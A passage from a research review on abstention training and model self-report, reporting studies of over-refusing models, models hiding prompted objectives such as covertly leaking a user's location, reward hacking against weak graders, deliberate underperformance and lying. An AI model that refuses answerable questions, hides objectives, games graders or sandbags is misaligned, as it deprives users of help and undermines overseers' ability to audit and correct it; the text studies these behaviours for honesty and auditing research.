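| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
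| Qwen 2.5 7B | R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Reward for right answers only | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

TruthRL removed well over half of the errors in both models, while right answers fell by about 1 point in Llama and 4 in Qwen. A comparison with models rewarded only for right answers gives a rough idea of what TruthRL held back. In Llama, that reward produced 5.7 points more right answers than TruthRL but also 42.8 points more wrong ones, so only about 12% of the extra answers were right. In Qwen, about 15% were. TruthRL therefore seems to have withheld few answers that the models could give reliably, though a probe might still have found the right answer to some of the questions they left unanswered.

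When the researchers supplied documents with the questions, Llama's right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4% with TruthRL and its errors fell from 54.1% to 18.8%. Qwen's right answers fell by one point. Llama's gain shows that training a model to abstain doesn't have to reduce its right answers, although Llama may have become better at using the documents rather than at recalling facts.

Changing the reward for declining moves the threshold. If that reward is r, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 > r, or p > (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r with Llama on one of the question sets, again with documents.

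| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50 removed 7.5 points of errors and only 1.1 points of right answers. Raising it to 0.75 removed another 3.6 points of errors, but also 6.1 points of right answers. The rule predicts this second result, because the questions the model newly declines are those it gets right between half and three quarters of the time. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) likewise found that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

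### Newer methods and a harder test

Several methods from 2026 adjust the reward to each question. In *TIAR* (2026), the reward for declining is 1 if all of the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. If the reward falls linearly between these values, the threshold for answering is still 0.5, but the difference in expected reward between answering and declining is twice as large as in TruthRL.

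*REIN* (2026) penalises a model for declining if even one of its sampled answers is right. This could matter more for latent knowledge. If a model is right one time in ten and training samples eight answers, at least one is right 57% of the time. Training then pushes the model towards that answer and away from "I don't know". A reward with a threshold of 0.5 would usually favour declining to answer such a question. *KARL* (2026) also estimates what the model knows during training. It has the model explore answers first and learn when to decline later, so that the model doesn't settle on refusal too soon.

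*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well such training carries over to new settings. It asked 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft and gave each model five passages from an older copy of the game's wiki. That copy covers 700 of the questions. The other 300 concern features that appeared later, so the model should decline them. The study tested three models that other teams had fine-tuned to abstain and compared each with the Qwen 2.5 model it came from.

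| Fine-tuned model | Unanswerable questions declined | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 35.7% → 89.3% | 49.1% → 22.7% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 57.0% → 89.7% | 57.9% → 24.5% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 35.7% → 87.7% | 49.1% → 44.9% |

The larger Trust-Align model declined 401 of the 700 answerable questions. Its original version scored 52.4% on those questions, so declining them lowered accuracy over the full set by about 30 points. Most of the fall therefore came from withholding answers that the original model could give. On the questions it still attempted, the trained model was nearly as accurate as before.

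The comparison puts Trust-Align at a disadvantage because it was trained to answer only from supplied documents, while DeclineCraft also accepts answers from a model's memory. Abstain-R1 lost far less accuracy, but its prompt accounted for some of its refusals to answer. With the same prompt, the original model already declined 75.7% of the unanswerable questions.

### Right answers behind "unsure"

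Allowing a model to decline can suppress right answers even without training. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) told models to answer briefly and to say "unsure" if they didn't know, then looked at the tokens the models ranked highest. For Llama 3 8B on questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, the top token matched the right answer 17.2% of the time, and one of the top five did 57.9% of the time.

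The second figure is probably too high, because a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer. "New" would match "New York" even if the model was about to write "New Delhi".

A second experiment gives better evidence. When a model was about to say "unsure", the researchers blocked that answer, took the most likely informative token instead and let the model continue. On questions about well-known subjects, the accuracy of Llama 3 70B rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, and that of Llama 3 8B from 9.8% to 13.6%. Mistral 7B gained only 0.2 points. The method also blocked empty replies, so removing "unsure" may not account for the whole gain. These figures count only right answers. A model that can no longer say "unsure" will also make more false statements, so Tao and colleagues offer the method as a way to measure hidden knowledge and don't recommend it for ordinary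 use.

Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiment shows the same effect in a much newer model. Without a scoring rule, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the SimpleQA questions. When Kalai and colleagues added a sentence saying that only correct answers would earn credit and telling it to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it could correctly answer roughly a quarter of the questions it had been declining. The other three models had seldom declined, and their accuracy rose by a point at most.

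### Giving the answer and the odds

A model doesn't have to choose between a flat assertion and a refusal. It can give its best guess and say how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a reward that combines correctness and calibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it as

reward = c − (q − c)²

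where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence that the model states. The squared term is called the Brier score. If the chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is smallest when q equals p, and the expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The expected reward is never negative and grows with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer with its true confidence. For the three questions with chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the expected rewards are 0.81, 0.36 and 0.16. The model answers all three and still gets 1.9 right on average. A user who needs 75% confidence can ignore the last two answers, and someone with less at stake can use them.

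If the penalty were log loss, another common measure of calibration, which has no upper limit, the expected rewards for the second and third questions would be about −0.07 and −0.27. The model could then do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. With the Brier score, doing this never increases the expected reward.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) credits this approach with being the first to teach a model to reason and state calibrated confidence at the same time, but also reports that models trained on practical datasets can exploit confidence rewards. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by using the confidence expressed in the model's reasoning as well as in its answer, to improve calibration without losing much accuracy. This is encouraging, but it concerns calibration and accuracy,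 and provides little evidence about whether the training recovers answers that a probe could already read.

The threshold rule also depends on accurate confidence, which current models often lack. Kalai and colleagues told the four frontier models that declining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. The models declined more often, but all four would still have scored higher by declining every question.

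A probe ranks answers by how likely they are to be right, and a model that says "90% sure" of one answer and "40% sure" of another gives the user a similar ranking. The AUROC of its stated confidence can therefore approach the probe's even if the model gives no more right answers than before. Stated confidence won't help much with the Volvo question, because Gemma strongly favours BMW and would at best express some doubt about it. Training would have to change which answer Gemma ranks first to get "Volvo Buses" from it.

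Training on fixed "I don't know" labels is the most likely to widen the gap between what a model knows and what it says, particularly when the labels cover questions the model sometimes answers correctly or when refusal spreads to new subjects. A reward like TruthRL's widens the gap less if the confidence threshold for answering is moderate. The knowledge behind a refusal may still be easy to elicit, so an auditor examining a model trained to abstain should first tell it that wrong answers won't be penalized and ask for its best guess.

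## Whether training in self-report extends to what nobody can check

Elicitation matters more when a model has information that no grader has, such as an aim it is pursuing or a shortcut it took, than when its answer is easy to check, as with a trivia question. Developers can't reward correct reports of information they lack, so they have to train on admissions they can check and hope that the honesty carries over. Researchers test this by training a model to make one kind of admission and then asking for another kind, for which they know the correct answers but didn't train on them. A human simulator, which reports what a grader would believe, could also pass this test if it predicted a well-informed grader. Success therefore shows how far a habit of reporting spreads, but is weaker evidence about cases in which no human knows the answer.

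### From factual errors to hidden objectives

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions with a method they call self-report fine-tuning. Each question appears in two conversations, one where the assistant answers correctly and one where it answers falsely. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. Training on these 770 conversations teaches the model to make some factual mistakes and then to admit them.

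The researchers tested the model on four long tasks. In each, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) also contains a hidden objective and an instruction to keep it confidential. In one task, the model plans a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In another, it tutors a user while trying to get them to accept a suspicious link. The control runs have no hidden objective. After each run, the researchers asked the model whether it had one.

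The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective, for an F1 score of 0 (F1 here measures admissions, not refusals). After the training, F1 averaged 0.98, and the model falsely admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1% of control runs. The researchers divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as revealed if it appeared in at least five of ten rounds of questioning. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The original model revealed none, even when the researchers inserted an admission into its earlier turn. Giving the trained model an innocent cover story made no difference in three of the four tasks.

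But the hidden objective was in the prompt, so the model only had to report text that it could read. An aim acquired in training might be much harder to report. Confessing also meant disobeying the system prompt, and the training made the model more disobedient in general. When system and user instructions conflicted, it followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that disobedience is the main reason for the confessions, but their test can't fully separate it from honesty.

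Some models may hardly need the training. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed every detail without any fine-tuning when the researchers wrote the first words of its confession. This worked much less well when Claude had a cover story, which it mentioned in nearly every round of questioning.

### Admissions that match the model's beliefs

The habit spread only under certain conditions. When Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the admissions but not on the mistakes before them, it revealed no details of its hidden objectives, probably because it already admitted factual errors almost perfectly. Teaching the model to make mistakes without teaching it to admit them lowered the accuracy of its admissions from 99% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%, so the full method creates some of the dishonesty that it then trains away.

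They also separated what the model believes from what is true by using very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. In one version of the training data, the assistant calls that answer false. In the other, it calls the answer true, as the model apparently believes. Training on the first version largely eliminated the spread to hidden objectives, while training on the second preserved much of it.

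Training labels that are true but don't match the model's beliefs can therefore undermine honesty training. A dataset built from an answer key will include some questions on which the model is sincerely wrong, and each of these teaches it to say something it doesn't believe. For this kind of training, it seems safer to use only questions that the model reliably gets right.

### Confessions with a separate reward

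OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to admit shortcuts without giving it a reason to hide them. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, so a model that cheats on a task and says so can get full marks for the confession. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

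OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it left unreported depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 11% if the model broke them in 40% of cases, but 44% if it broke them in only 10%.

Most of the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model didn't detect. Better incentives can't correct the second kind. For example, a model that ranks BMW first as the maker of the Volvo B58, and doesn't detect the error, can't report it.

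OpenAI's confession training doesn't require anyone to know whether the model broke a rule. The reward model scores the confession on whether it is complete and supported by evidence. This assumes that a true account is easier to produce than a coherent false one. To test how much depends on a good grader, OpenAI used a weak one for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit it in its answers, which scored higher with the weak grader but lower with a stronger one as training went on. Yet its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures to follow instructions.

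This is evidence against the simplest version of the view that training only teaches what graders accept, since telling the truth was the easiest way to satisfy even a poor grader. But this result may depend on the evidence in the transcript. A false account of a rigged test has to explain away the code that rigged it. If a model misstates a fact that only its activations contain, the grader has nothing to compare the confession with, and a false account may be as easy to produce as a true one. The experiment was also small, and OpenAI calls it a proof of concept.

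### A second persona that reviews the answer

In Anthropic's test on 32 dishonest models, training a separate honest persona did not help. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, had more success with a persona trained specifically to review the model's behaviour. This persona is a low-rank correction to the weights that stays off while the main model answers. The software then switches it on, and the persona writes a review that ends in PASS or FAIL.

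To produce the training data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two system prompts each, one neutral and one that invites misbehaviour, which might, for example, tell the model to avoid upsetting the author of a weak essay. The main model answered under both prompts, and Claude wrote the reviews knowing which prompt had led to which answer. The persona therefore couldn't match the reviews just by imitating a reader who saw only the answer.

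The test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit a reward model's supposed biases and never admit it. The biases are fictional, so an outside reader cannot know about them. Half of the test answers showed such a bias.

| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Unbiased answers passed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The biased model itself | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
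| The original Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona, trained on data from the original Llama | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Honest persona, trained on other kinds of misbehaviour only | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |

The original Llama is the more informative baseline because it shows that a reader with no knowledge of the biases can still catch nearly half of the biased answers. Training that model as a reviewer in the same way would have made the comparison fairer. But the persona's written reviews often named the exact bias involved. When the researchers activated the persona in an empty conversation and asked about its training, it listed biases, including a habit of asking for tips when it writes in German, which it could hardly have inferred without any answers to read.

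Dietz and colleagues estimated how much the persona depends on such inside knowledge by pairing answers with the wrong system prompts. This lowered the accuracy of a persona in Gemma 3 12B by 9.2 points on the model's own answers. The drop was 4.5 points when they trained and tested the persona on answers from a different model, about which Gemma has no inside knowledge. They attribute the 4.5 points to surface cues and the remaining 4.7 to knowledge of the model's own reasoning. This is only a rough estimate, because surface cues may not matter equally in both cases.

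The persona handled most unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour well, but it detected made-up statistics very poorly unless its training included them. The researchers suggest that a model registers when it is flattering a user but may not represent a number it invents as false. The missed confessions in GPT-5 Thinking have a similar explanation.

### Adapters that describe hidden behaviour

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one adapter that makes every copy describe its own habit, and attached it to models with habits that were not in the adapter's training.

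On 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a behaviour, an automated investigator with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The model with the fictional biases reported 16 of its 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never stated its underlying aim of getting high scores from reward models. It had learned the biases partly from synthetic documents, so some of its reports, both with this adapter and under the honest persona, may repeat those documents rather than describe its behaviour.

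The adapter is less effective for behaviour that a model already had when the adapter was trained. Descriptions of two hidden behaviours were correct 22–26% of the time when the researchers added the behaviour after training the adapter, but only 8–10% of the time when the model had it beforehand. An undesirable aim from a developer's main training would also be present before the adapter was trained.

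The method gave erratic results in an outside test. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried an introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. They asked each model 100 questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five replies described the behaviour. The success rate was 1.00 for a model that works French phrases into English replies, but 0.00 for one that switches to French entirely. Almost all of the second model's replies confidently described some other, nonexistent behaviour. The adapter also scored 1.00 on one other behaviour, but both behaviours with perfect scores may have been in its training data.

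Across all eight models, 59% of replies with the adapter described a behaviour the model didn't have. Kutsyk and Zieliński reduced this to 29% by training a new adapter for each model on that model's own fine-tuning data. When the model answers questions about itself, the new adapter keeps the model's activations close to the direction that distinguishes the fine-tuning prompts from ordinary ones. Reports of the behaviour became common only once the model had learned it. The success rate was at most 0.08 in an early checkpoint that had seen much of the data but seldom switched to French, and above 0.50 in later checkpoints that switched reliably. This suggests that the adapter draws on something in the model and doesn't merely repeat the data.

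### Lie detectors that work on familiar lies

Training models to answer "did you lie?" directly has produced the least encouraging results. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, including making false claims for an employer, playing chess badly on purpose and agreeing with a user's mistakes. They trained Gemma 3 models on half of the kinds of lie and tested them on the rest. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but levelled off at 0.70–0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting alone.

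More training and more varied data didn't help. Most of the improvement on familiar lies came within the first 400 examples. Detectors seemed to transfer between lies that were similar on the surface. One trained on models that deny being able to draw with text characters also worked on chess, where the model again pretends to lack an ability, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. The much larger Qwen3-235B reached 0.98–0.99 with a simple prompt. Models also judged a transcript better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they had.

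Some of these lies may have been impossible for the model to recognise. In one setting, the examples in the prompt mark correct answers with a star. The model then picks a starred wrong answer and justifies it without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues point out that the part of the computation that writes the explanation may have no access to the reason for the choice. If so, training can't teach the model to report that reason. The labels were also unreliable, since about a quarter changed when a stronger model reviewed them.

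These results are compatible with those on self-report fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 could read its hidden objective in the prompt, so it only needed to stop denying it. A greater willingness to confess wouldn't have raised Gemma's AUROC. The training also differed, because Gemma learned to choose between two letters, which may teach it to classify transcripts without making it more honest in conversation.

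### Whether dishonesty spreads

The experiment in which training on true and false answers had matching effects also included a stricter test of whether dishonesty spreads. The researchers had Qwen 2.5 32B guess from a blog post whether its author was a man or a woman, and kept only 34 responses that argued persuasively for the wrong answer. A linear probe on the model's activations from before it began to reason still recovered the right answer for 74% of these responses.

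Training on these responses spread the dishonesty, but only weakly. The model's answers about politically censored subjects moved somewhat towards the Chinese government's account, which no other training set had caused. Its honesty under pressure on the MASK benchmark didn't change.

This doesn't imply that honesty would spread just as weakly. There were only thirty-four examples, and the probe agreed with the false answer on about a quarter of them, so those may not have contradicted what the model represented. The model also has to infer an author's sex, and a wrong guess may not register as a lie. Training on blatant falsehoods can have broader effects. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested one model that had been trained only to give absurd answers to trivia questions, such as naming Paris as the capital of Latvia. Under certain system prompts, it gave false answers to direct questions of any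 kind. Still, the result from the thirty-four examples counts against the idea that any conflict between a model's answer and its latent knowledge is enough to teach a general policy.

### False confessions

A model that confesses more often isn't necessarily more accurate about itself. Suppose it lies in 50 of 100 conversations. Before training, it admits 5 of the lies and never confesses falsely. After training, it admits 40 but also confesses to lying in 35 of the 50 honest conversations. F1 rises from 0.18 to 0.64, but balanced accuracy stays at 55%. GPT-4.1's low rate of false admissions rules out such indiscriminate confessing as the explanation for self-report fine-tuning's success. In the larger censored Qwen model, however, honesty training added only false confessions.

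Models sometimes make false confessions even without such training. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions to the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, the starting point for many auditing experiments, and it gave false confessions on four. It said it had a "hidden objective" but, when asked separately, denied having a "secret objective". It also confessed to four specific hidden behaviours in 17.5–20% of its answers when asked about them, compared with 0–2.5% for two newer Qwen models. The version with the fictional biases said it secretly wanted to take over the world, but denied that anyone had trained it to exploit reward models.

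An admission is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how often models without the admitted behaviour make it too. Shenoy and colleagues found that, with their adapter, two models trained to underperform on purpose said something to that effect in 33.0% of responses, while similar models without this behaviour did so in 15.8%. At these rates, if one model in ten underperformed on purpose, about 19% of such admissions would be true.

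Some admissions are easy to check once the model has made them. If a model reports that it asks for tips in German conversations, an auditor can write to it in German to find out. Nobody needs to have suspected the habit beforehand, and a false report wastes only the time spent checking it, so self-report can be useful even when it is often wrong. Auditors can't test an admission this way if it concerns what a model intends or a fact that no human can establish. The value of such an admission depends on how accurate the model's reports are about things that people can check.
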